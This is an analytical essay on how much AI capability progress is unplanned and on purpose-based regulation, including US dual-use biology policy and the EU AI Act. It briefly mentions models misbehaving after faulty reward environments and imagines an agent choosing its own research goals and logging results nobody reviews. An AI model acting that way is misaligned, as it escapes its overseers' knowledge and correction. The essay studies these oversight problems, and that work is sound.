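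### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Developers have openly made famous mathematical problems a target, so the proofs of 2026 were planned. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving famous problems as a benchmark harms their subject. A month later, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

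Few people seem to have expected the pace of progress in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. The previous record for a full year was four. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, brought forward a forecast for superhuman AI, citing progress in mathematics as a major reason.

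OpenAI's models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and a version for the proof-checking program Lean was ready the next day. OpenAI noticed this success easily because someone had posed the problem and was waiting for the answer, which was not the case for an ability like chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Why developers' accounts can mislead

Developers have several reasons to overstate how much a new capability surprised them. A program that taught itself Bengali is a more appealing television story than one that learned it from 200 million pieces of text. Saying that a dangerous skill "emerged" also protects a company from accusations that it built a hacking tool, and from any law that covers only tools built for hacking.

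In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

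Companies also have reasons to understate surprise. If a company says it didn't expect a skill, people may ask what else it has missed. If it says it trained for the skill, it can present this as foresight, and OpenAI announced its vulnerability training alongside new safeguards and a programme for defenders. Researchers may also make their work look more deliberate than it was when they write it up, as scientists did in the *Citation Classics* papers.

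Outsiders can check claims about a model's skill much more easily than claims about its developers' intent. ExploitBench's creators verified the results and transcripts that Anthropic sent them. In April, over 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them. For some, it published a digital fingerprint of a sealed document that it promised to release later, which will let readers confirm that the document has not changed. No test of a finished model can show what its developers were trying to do. Training plans and records of what the developers rewarded could show this, but the developers hold those documents.

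The table covers the three questions for each case and lists Mythos Preview's two security skills separately. It can only include abilities that somebody noticed, so the last column is bound to look reassuring.

| Case | A goal? | Predicted? | Noticed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (2017) | Judging sentiment, yes; a single unit for it, no | No | Yes, by the researchers who trained it |
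| GPT-3, few-shot learning (2020) | Arguably | Yes | Yes, before release |
| GPT-3, programming (2020) | No | No known forecast | Yes, probably by the time of the GPT-3 paper |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | No | No known forecast | No, about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper |
| Grokking (2022) | Learning the rule, yes | Not the delay | Yes, in small research models |
| PaLM, Bengali translation (2023) | No, according to Google | Some Bengali was predictable from the training text | Yes, by Google, though the date is unclear |
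| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Better reasoning, yes; rechecking its work, no | Partly, after OpenAI's o1 | Yes, during training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finding flaws (2026) | Yes | Broadly | Yes, before release |
| Mythos Preview, finding flaws (2026) | Yes for an earlier model; not explicitly for this one | Yes, since Opus 4.6 could already do it | Yes, before the announcement |
| Mythos Preview, writing exploits (2026) | No | The direction, but not the date or size | Yes, within six weeks of first internal use |
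| Proofs of famous open problems (2026) | Yes | Not the pace | Yes, almost at once |

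## How much of AI progress is unplanned

Four of the eleven cases in the table of AI surprises, or 36 per cent, have a plain "no" in the column for goals. This is not a rate of unplanned progress, because nobody keeps a register of everything AI models can do. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues could divide accidental drugs by all the small-molecule drugs in DrugBank, but AI abilities have no such list. The figure also depends on how finely we divide abilities. If we split GPT-3's programming into one entry for each of ten programming languages, 13 of 20 entries would be unplanned, or 65 per cent.

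Estimating the unplanned share makes more sense for something that has a total, such as the rise in models' overall capability, the efficiency gains from new research methods, or the skills of a particular model. The estimate varies greatly depending on which of these three is used.

### Overall capability

Companies buy chips and hire researchers to make their models better in general, so a general rise in performance is what they paid for. Much of the rise comes from better algorithms for building and training models, which researchers look for deliberately. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers could reach the same performance with roughly a sixth of the computation needed the year before. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article publishing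 Anthropic's loss figures, gives his view that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

The most detailed outside study of this work is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public version of the assessment focuses on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

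The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI's own help with research caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that guess.

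Anthropic wanted more capable models and wanted AI to help build them, so both results were planned. Judged against goals this broad, almost none of the progress is unplanned. That is partly because such goals cover almost anything, even Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which Anthropic had not named as a goal.

### Research methods

A method can also serve a goal that its inventors did not have. The usual example is the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. To find out how much such borrowed methods matter, we need to know how much each one contributed.

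Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, divided up the efficiency gains in pre-training between 2012 and 2023. They measured each method by how much computation it saves. If a model with the new method needs a tenth of the computation to match a model without it, the gain is tenfold. Gains multiply, so a method's share of the total is

share = ln(gain from the method) / ln(total gain).

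Two tenfold gains therefore make a hundredfold gain, and each is counted as contributing half. The study does not include the purposes in the table's last column.

| Change | Gain | Share of total | What its inventors wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network | 352-fold | 72% | Mainly better translation |
| Better balance between a model's size and its training data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Better language models |
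| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% | Mixed |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

The gain in the middle row came from correcting an earlier scaling law. That law, published in 2020, led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they learned from. A 2022 study found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text at the same rate. The gain was planned, because the study's purpose was to train language models efficiently.

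Most of the other changes saved little computation. When Gundlach and colleagues removed components one at a time from a small transformer, most removals increased the computation it needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. All the changes since the LSTM, including the transformer, together reduced computation 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold.

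If translation counts as a different purpose, 72 per cent of the gain came from the transformer, a method invented for something else. But "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, also tested it on parsing sentences and announced plans to use it on images, audio and video. The transformer's inventors wanted a better general method for handling sequences, and translation was the main test. If that broader goal counts as the purpose, the unplanned share could be zero.

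A middle interpretation counts as unplanned only the part of the gain that grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 computing budgets and about 352 times as efficient at the larger budgets of 2023. The transformer's inventors could fairly claim the 77-fold gain as their goal. The increase from 77-fold to 352-fold makes up about 19 per cent of the total gain. That share is approximate because the 2017 and 2023 estimates use slightly different versions of the transformer.

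These numbers are extrapolated a long way from small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. An earlier study also put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data and many small innovations may explain the gap. If all of the missing gain was planned, the transformer's share drops from 72 to 59 per cent.

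More recent progress has depended less on borrowed inventions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten tests. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were deliberately selecting text that would improve a model, using classifiers trained for that purpose.

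Patel and Han's models all start from the transformer, so the period they study excludes the largest borrowed invention. They also warn that carefully selecting data probably helps small models more than large ones, and that many design changes were valuable because they kept large training runs from failing. Their comparison counts little of that benefit. Still, the two studies suggest that the unplanned share of progress depends heavily on whether the period includes one rare invention.

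### Particular skills

Developers choose specific tasks for post-training, so how much models improve at that stage is one clue to how many skills developers target. According to 凤凰网, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pre-training (about 0.279), but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. Post-training presumably explains most of these differences in scores.

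Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each of which gives a model a task and rewards it for success. This suggests the company deliberately targets many specific skills. We can't tell from this how much progress is planned, because Anthropic has not published a list of the environments and practice on one task can improve performance on another. A mistake in a single reward can also teach a model habits that nobody wanted. Kaplan connects some recent cases of misbehaviour to faulty environments.

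A simple formula makes the assumptions visible. Let t be the share of a new model's skills that had training tasks of their own. Let g be the share of the remaining skills that somebody had still named as a goal, perhaps expecting them to come from pre-training. The unplanned share is then

u = (1 − t) × (1 − g).

If half the skills had training tasks and developers had named 40 per cent of the rest, u would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The table is an illustration. Its figures for overall capability and particular skills are invented, and its figures for research methods count everything except the transformer as planned.

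| | Low reading | Middle reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall capability | 0%: all of it was the goal | 5%: a twentieth was a by-product of work on narrower goals | 10%: a tenth was a by-product |
| Efficiency gains from research methods, 2012–2023 | 0%: the transformer had a general purpose | 19%: only its growing advantage was unplanned | 72%: its purpose was translation |
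| Skills of a new model | 10%: t = 0.8, g = 0.5 | 30%: t = 0.5, g = 0.4 | 60%: t = 0.2, g = 0.25 |

The low reading seems closest for overall capability. For research methods, the middle reading is more reasonable than the high one, because a better network for handling language was clearly part of what the transformer's inventors wanted. Public evidence offers no good way to choose among the readings for skills. Heavier use of reinforcement learning has probably raised t since GPT-3, whose developers did little to target individual skills.

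A developer could do much better than this table with records it already has. It could adapt Aslan and colleagues' method by comparing its training tasks with the results of a broad set of tests, then counting the categories in which a model improved without any training tasks. Unlike the table, this count would have a denominator, though it would still miss skills outside the tests.

### Forecast errors in 2025 and 2026

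Forecasts are easier to check than goals because people publish them, and anyone can see whether they were right once the forecast date arrives. The table compares some forecasts and earlier trends with later measurements.

| Quantity | Forecast or earlier trend | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenAI's own code | Falling by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 | Falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026 |
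| Length of tasks that models can complete half the time | Growing about threefold a year before 2024 | Growing about tenfold a year |
| Anthropic's pace on AECI, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, in one researcher's forecast for 2026 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Mythos Preview's score on AECI | The trend in Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 | 5.8 points above the trend |

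The loss figures are the most surprising, since loss is supposed to be the predictable part of AI progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken about four and a half years to fall by 0.1, but at the rate since February 2026 it takes under eight months.

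This does not refute scaling laws, which predict the loss of a model trained in a known way with a known amount of computation. They cannot predict when a company will find better data or a better method. 凤凰网 also reports that progress in general capability did not speed up as much as the fall in loss did, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would have left the timing of new abilities uncertain.

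METR measures task length much as AISI does, but at a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the early 2026 update, notes that METR's older estimate had this length doubling every seven months. That is about 11-fold growth over two years, whereas tenfold growth each year gives 100-fold. The post forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

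The forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts it with METR's result and adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to make 14 to 16 months of progress at the old pace in a year, while METR's estimate implies about 23. The gap is much smaller with the figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models.

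Mowshowitz was not surprised. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5. People at a company can already know about an acceleration that most outside experts did not foresee.

Some people think outsiders could also have predicted Anthropic's speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that later discussed METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the capability index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic was simply late in scaling up the same kind of reinforcement learning, its speed-up had a precedent. This explanation is plausible, but it would not account for the evidence Anthropic asked METR to redact. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found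 strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and had also credited reasoning models.

Mythos Preview was ahead of trend by a similar amount in general capability and in security skills. It scored 5.8 points above trend on Anthropic's general index, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so it was roughly five months early. On Epoch AI's security index, it was about seven months early. The two indices differ, but the jump in security skills might need no special explanation, because a model that is ahead of trend in general will probably be ahead in hacking too. This supports Anthropic's description of the skill as a by-product.

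The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend. Forecasts that assumed a permanently faster pace after Mythos Preview would have overestimated it. But Opus 4.7 was a less capable model from a different product line, so its result is not evidence that the frontier had slowed.

All the misses in the table are underestimates. Analysts may be more likely to write about a trend that breaks than one that holds, which would make forecasting look worse than it is. Even so, developers were actively trying to achieve nearly all of this progress. The largest forecast errors of 2026 were about how fast planned advances arrived. A company could keep perfect records of its goals and still be unprepared for how soon it reached them.

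Speed also makes it harder to notice an advance in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But Anthropic had judged that those models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, and METR thought they might already have.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

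The comparison works best for new tools and unexpected by-products. Krauss found that major discoveries tend to follow soon after a powerful new instrument. A larger model gives researchers a similar chance of discovery, because they can try things on it that no earlier model could do. Makers of both drugs and models also learn some of their products' effects from users. Pfizer learned of sildenafil's unexpected effect from its volunteers, and OpenAI's customers had access to chain-of-thought reasoning before anyone described it.

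The differences between AI and chemistry are at least as important for oversight as the similarities. Thousands of laboratories do chemistry, while a small number of companies train frontier models, so an overseer could plausibly keep track of all of them. But this also means fewer organisations are looking for unexpected advances. If all the companies neglect the same test, there may be nobody else who can run it before release.

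Researchers can also retest an old model. Once Wei's team had described chain-of-thought prompting, anyone with access to GPT-3 could check whether it worked there. Testers can find out what a model could have done years earlier, provided that somebody has kept a copy and thought of the question. Doctors who began to suspect that ketamine relieved depression, by contrast, could not go back and measure the moods of their patients from 1970, so they needed new patients and new trials.

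A drug usually has a stated use, so a second use stands out. A general-purpose model is meant to be useful for almost everything, so it is much harder to say when it has gone beyond its purpose. This is the main reason not to apply to AI the rates of one in six from the sciences or 24.1 per cent from drugs, which count discoveries and products that already had names.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that AI developers can train a system directly against the measure they use to judge it, then test it and repeat. Practical and ethical limits prevent medical researchers from doing this with patients. AI developers can therefore turn a surprising ability into a target quickly. OpenAI turned GPT-3's programming ability into Codex in about a year, while moclobemide, which failed as a drug for blood fats, took 20 years to become an antidepressant in European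 practice. Any count of unplanned abilities in AI will go out of date faster than a similar count in medicine, because developers keep turning these abilities into goals.

AI researchers also create the systems they study. A chemist may discover a property that a molecule already had, but a new model's abilities depend on choices its developer made and could have recorded. A company that holds such records can therefore measure the rate of unplanned advances more easily than drug historians, who have had to work from memoirs and published papers.

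### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes that companies publish how well they oversee their AI agents.

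Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12.

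Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. The argument uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If a company also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice the labour. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers have become more productive would buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to under half. One could reply that AI led the company to buy the extra compute, and so still caused the acceleration indirectly.

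Neither calculation shows how planned automated research will be, but there is a good case that it will be more planned than research is now. People give an AI agent a task and a measure of success, and much of the agent's work is testing variations until the measure improves. Patel and Han mention Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find this way. Antidepressant research became more planned when chemists began designing drugs for known targets, and AI research could do the same.

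The number of unplanned results could rise even if their share falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's researchers produce 1,000 results a year and 20 per cent are unplanned. Automation then raises the total to 10,000 and lowers the share to 10 per cent, so the number of unplanned results rises from 200 to 1,000 a year. If staff can examine only 1,000 results a year, chosen at random, they used to see all 200 unplanned results and now see about 100. The other 900 or so go unexamined unless the company has AI systems check them.

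AI systems could be good at finding unexpected results, since they can read every log in full, but somebody has to ask them to look. Jansky's superiors ignored a radio signal from the centre of the galaxy because it had little to do with their telephone business. An agent rewarded only for raising one score might similarly ignore an odd result that has little to do with that score.

Automation could also make the timing of advances less predictable. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first because large training runs are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in these trials, and some could even make small models worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated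 researchers could then accumulate improvements that have little effect until the company's next large training run.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects scale dependence to slow automated research only slightly, because companies probably remeasure their algorithms every few months at current scales. Frequent measurement would also shorten the time in which hidden improvements could accumulate. Davidson is guessing at companies' measurement practices and asks them to publish the data.

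The meaning of "unplanned" becomes less clear if AI systems start to choose their own research questions. Suppose an agent decides to study how models plan over long periods, makes an advance, and records it in a log that nobody reads. By the strict definition the advance was planned, because the agent had a goal. But it would be no different from an accident for the company's managers, who never set that goal and do not know about the result.

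## Rules triggered by a declared purpose

Under a declared-purpose rule, an applicant states what a project or product is for, and a reviewer decides whether to allow it. Most reviewers also consider what else the work could foreseeably produce. Permission covers only the stated aim, so an applicant who wants to do something different has to apply again.

A rule that reviews only declared aims misses every unplanned advance. If the reviewer also considers foreseeable results, the rule can catch an unplanned advance that somebody predicted, such as a translation model's skill at programming. No review of a proposal will catch an advance that was unplanned and unforeseen, so the rule then depends on requiring applicants to return to the reviewer when the results differ from what they described.

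### Dual-use biology in the United States

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help somebody do harm. The US government has had a policy for federally funded work of this kind since 2012. It combined that policy with two later ones in a single system that relied heavily on lists (United States Government, 2024).

Most of the work it covered had to meet three conditions. The researchers were using an agent from a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. The work produced, or experts could reasonably anticipate that it would produce, one of nine listed outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily. The institution or the funding agency also judged that somebody could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Separate, stricter rules applied to pathogens that could cause a pandemic in people.

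The investigator first assessed whether the work was covered. If it seemed to be, a committee at the institution checked the assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The experiments could not start until the funding agency approved the plan.

The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" outcomes as those that experts in the field would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes they thought possible but highly unlikely. The review therefore considered what experts could predict as well as what the applicant intended. To catch surprises, the policy also required investigators who realised during an experiment that the work might be covered to stop, tell the institution and the funder, and go through the review.

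### What reviewers saw of the mousepox experiment

An Australian experiment published in 2001 is a good test of both safeguards. Mouse populations in Australia explode every four years or so, and each plague cost the grain industry about $75 million (Cohen, 2002, *Designer Bugs*). Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, scientists in Canberra, were trying to control the mice with an engineered mousepox virus that would make them infertile.

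On 21 January 1998 their team infected ten mice of a strain that normally survives even the deadliest known mousepox. All ten were dead by the end of the month. In November, Jackson learned that the virus also killed 60 per cent of vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not harm people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and the researchers saw at once what their results might mean for the smallpox vaccine. *Dual-use decision making* gives different death rates, including 100 per cent for vaccinated mice, but vaccination often failed in both accounts.

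Two committees had reviewed the proposal, one at Australia's national science agency and one that advised the government on genetic modification. The researchers had told them that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely, because mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant. Jackson recalled that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. Jackson also noted that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus.

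The lethal virus was therefore unplanned but not entirely unforeseen. The reviewers were aware of the possibility and seem to have treated it as a containment issue. The virus never escaped, so containment was adequate. The greater risk was that somebody could apply the finding to a human disease, but a committee checking the safety of a pest-control project had little reason to ask about that.

The researchers noticed the effect within days but were unsure how to handle it or whether to publish. They consulted colleagues and two smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The head of the science agency then asked the Australian government, which had no objection because the work did not violate the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. That treaty is a declared-purpose rule because it bans biological agents that have no peaceful or defensive justification, and pest control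 is a peaceful purpose.

The paper appeared in February 2001, more than two years after the result in vaccinated mice. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the government thought publication was safer partly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. The argument is reasonable, but the discovery had already been made, and the only choice left was whether to share it.

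The US policy of 2024 would probably not have done better, even if the work had been American and federally funded. Its list covered regulated "select agents" and dangerous human pathogens, and mousepox virus is neither, so the duty to stop and report would not have applied even after all ten mice died. The policy encouraged researchers to watch for risks from unlisted agents but let them decide how to respond.

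### The 2025 order and the policy that followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the order as rescinding the 2024 policy and calling for it to be revised or replaced.

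The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026) now bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven dangerous outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. "Seeks" covers the researcher's aim, "substantial risk" covers what experts can predict, and "achieves" covers the result, whatever anyone intended or expected.

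Work that could have such an outcome may still receive funding, but only after an independent body has reviewed it. The policy drops the list of agents and applies to any microbe that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things, so it would cover mousepox. The table applies both policies to the mousepox experiment, again assuming that it was American and federally funded.

| Stage | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
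|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Probably not covered, because the virus is not listed | Independent review, if experts see more than a remote chance of a dangerous result |
| January 1998: all ten resistant mice die | No duty to report | Stop work and notify the institution and funder, within 24 hours if the result may be of the banned kind |
| November 1998: vaccinated mice die | No duty to report | The experiment could not have gone ahead without a review |

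The last column depends on whether officials would have thought a mouse virus could seriously harm society. They probably would have, because the 2026 policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm.

On this reading, the duty to report could have prevented the second discovery but not the first. Jackson and Ramshaw tested vaccinated mice to find out how bad the January result was. Under the 2026 policy, other people would have had a say in whether they ran that test.

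Much less has changed at the proposal stage. The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", and both exclude results that experts think highly unlikely. Jackson and Ramshaw called a lethal virus unlikely, so a reviewer could have decided either way about their proposal.

The policy also encourages, but does not require, institutions that receive no federal money to follow it. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy does apply once somebody proposes to make an agent designed this way. A committee led by the White House science office will monitor research that combines biology and AI.

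The new system was not fully working by late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they publish it and the independent review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told investigators that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rule changes for researchers, listed notices up to 16 November and still showed the NIH guidance as pending.

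Scientists disagree about whether the policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A precise list of agents would have missed mousepox, but a definition broad enough to include it also covers a great deal of harmless work.

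### Whether investigators report

A duty to report helps only if investigators recognise a reportable result and come forward. No public audit seems to measure how often they do, so the evidence is indirect.

In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues ran a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording ambiguous, and one said that people "literally don't know how to apply this". The participants were invited and the policy had not yet taken effect, so the workshop cannot show how many results go unreported. But the ambiguity they described suggests that two universities could have treated the same result differently. Gillum and colleagues also cite research showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements, which is a concern when the investigator makes the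 first assessment.

The 2026 policy has stronger penalties. An investigator who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result of the banned kind can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. But an investigator who reports the result can lose funding too, because the government will not fund research that achieves such a result.

Suppose a laboratory has two years left on its only grant, and reporting a result would end the grant. If the laboratory hides the result and the government finds out, it loses those two years and another five. Hiding the result therefore loses 7*q* years of funding on average, where *q* is the chance of discovery, and reporting it loses two. If only funding mattered, the laboratory would do better to hide the result whenever *q* is below two sevenths, about 29 per cent. Most scientists have other reasons to be honest,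 and reporting may only lead to a change in the experiment. Still, a rule that relies on reports should ensure that laboratories lose as little as possible by reporting.

The independent body may audit up to 25 per cent of the declarations in which investigators say their proposals raise no concern. These audits could expose a dishonest or careless proposal. They are less likely to find an unexpected result, because the declaration may have been accurate when the investigator signed it.

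Discovery may be more likely to come from colleagues. Every grant must now state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of the money recovered. A technician who saw the dead mice would therefore have a financial reason to speak up, at least if the laboratory later certified that it was complying.

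### Drugs approved for one use and prescribed for another

Medicine has long dealt with products that turn out to do something other than what they were developed for. To sell a drug for particular uses in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for those uses. The company cannot limit the intended use just by writing a narrow label, because FDA regulations let officials infer it from advertisements, what sales staff tell doctors and the circumstances of the sale.

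Before Pfizer could sell its angina compound for erectile dysfunction, it needed new trials and approval for that use. The rule worked well in this case because Pfizer wanted to advertise the discovery and could legally do so only by bringing it to the regulator.

Doctors are much freer. Once a drug is on the market, they may generally prescribe it for conditions it wasn't approved to treat if they think it will help. This is called off-label prescribing. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21 per cent of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label, and that 73 per cent of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. By these estimates, roughly 15 per cent of all use of those drugs had neither regulatory approval nor good evidence behind it.

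Some of that prescribing surely helped patients. Off-label use also lets unplanned discoveries spread without a company pursuing them. Doctors could give ketamine to people with depression for years before regulators approved esketamine in 2019. But nobody has to test a new use that spreads this way, and a company has little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that competitors can also make. Ketamine's patents had expired long before the first pilot study in 2000, which, along with its reputation as a recreational drug, may explain part of the delay.

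Since 2021 the FDA's regulations have stated explicitly that a company does not intend a new use merely because it knows doctors are prescribing its drug for that use. This is fair to the company, which does not control doctors. It also means that an unplanned use need not trigger a new review, even if it is widespread and well known.

This arrangement is tolerable because drugs have safeguards besides the declared use. Early trials test whether a drug is toxic, which matters for any use. A trained person usually decides whether a patient gets the drug, and safety monitoring continues after approval. By contrast, someone who discovers a new use for a released AI model usually doesn't need anyone's permission to try it.

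Declared uses still have legal force. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the painkiller Bextra for uses the FDA had not approved, and a Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony over the drug. Prosecutors could compare what the company had permission to promote with what its sales staff had promoted, without having to prove that each off-label prescription had harmed somebody.

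### How the EU AI Act outgrew "intended purpose"

The European Commission used a similar idea in its April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, which defined a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intended, according to the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a very similar definition.

A system's purpose largely determined its provider's duties. The provider of a system for sorting job applications, which was classed as high-risk, would have to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight, while the provider of a system for recommending films would have few duties or none. Providers of high-risk systems would also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the proposal, like the American biology policies, covered a little more than the stated purpose. A customer who changed the purpose of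 a high-risk system would take over the provider's duties.

Rules triggered by a declared purpose work for software that does one job. A language model can sort job applications, recommend films and write programs, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants. GPT-3 had been available for almost a year when the Commission published its proposal, which had no separate rules for such models. Later drafts handled the problem in different ways.

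| Text | Date | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | No separate rules |
| Compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council | November 2021 | Not covered merely for being on the market; whoever gives the system a regulated purpose takes on the duties |
| Position of the Council, which represents member governments | December 2022 | Some high-risk duties apply if the system could have a high-risk use, unless the provider rules out all such uses |
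| European Parliament's position | June 2023 | Duties for "foundation models", whatever their use |
| Final Act | June 2024 | A separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |

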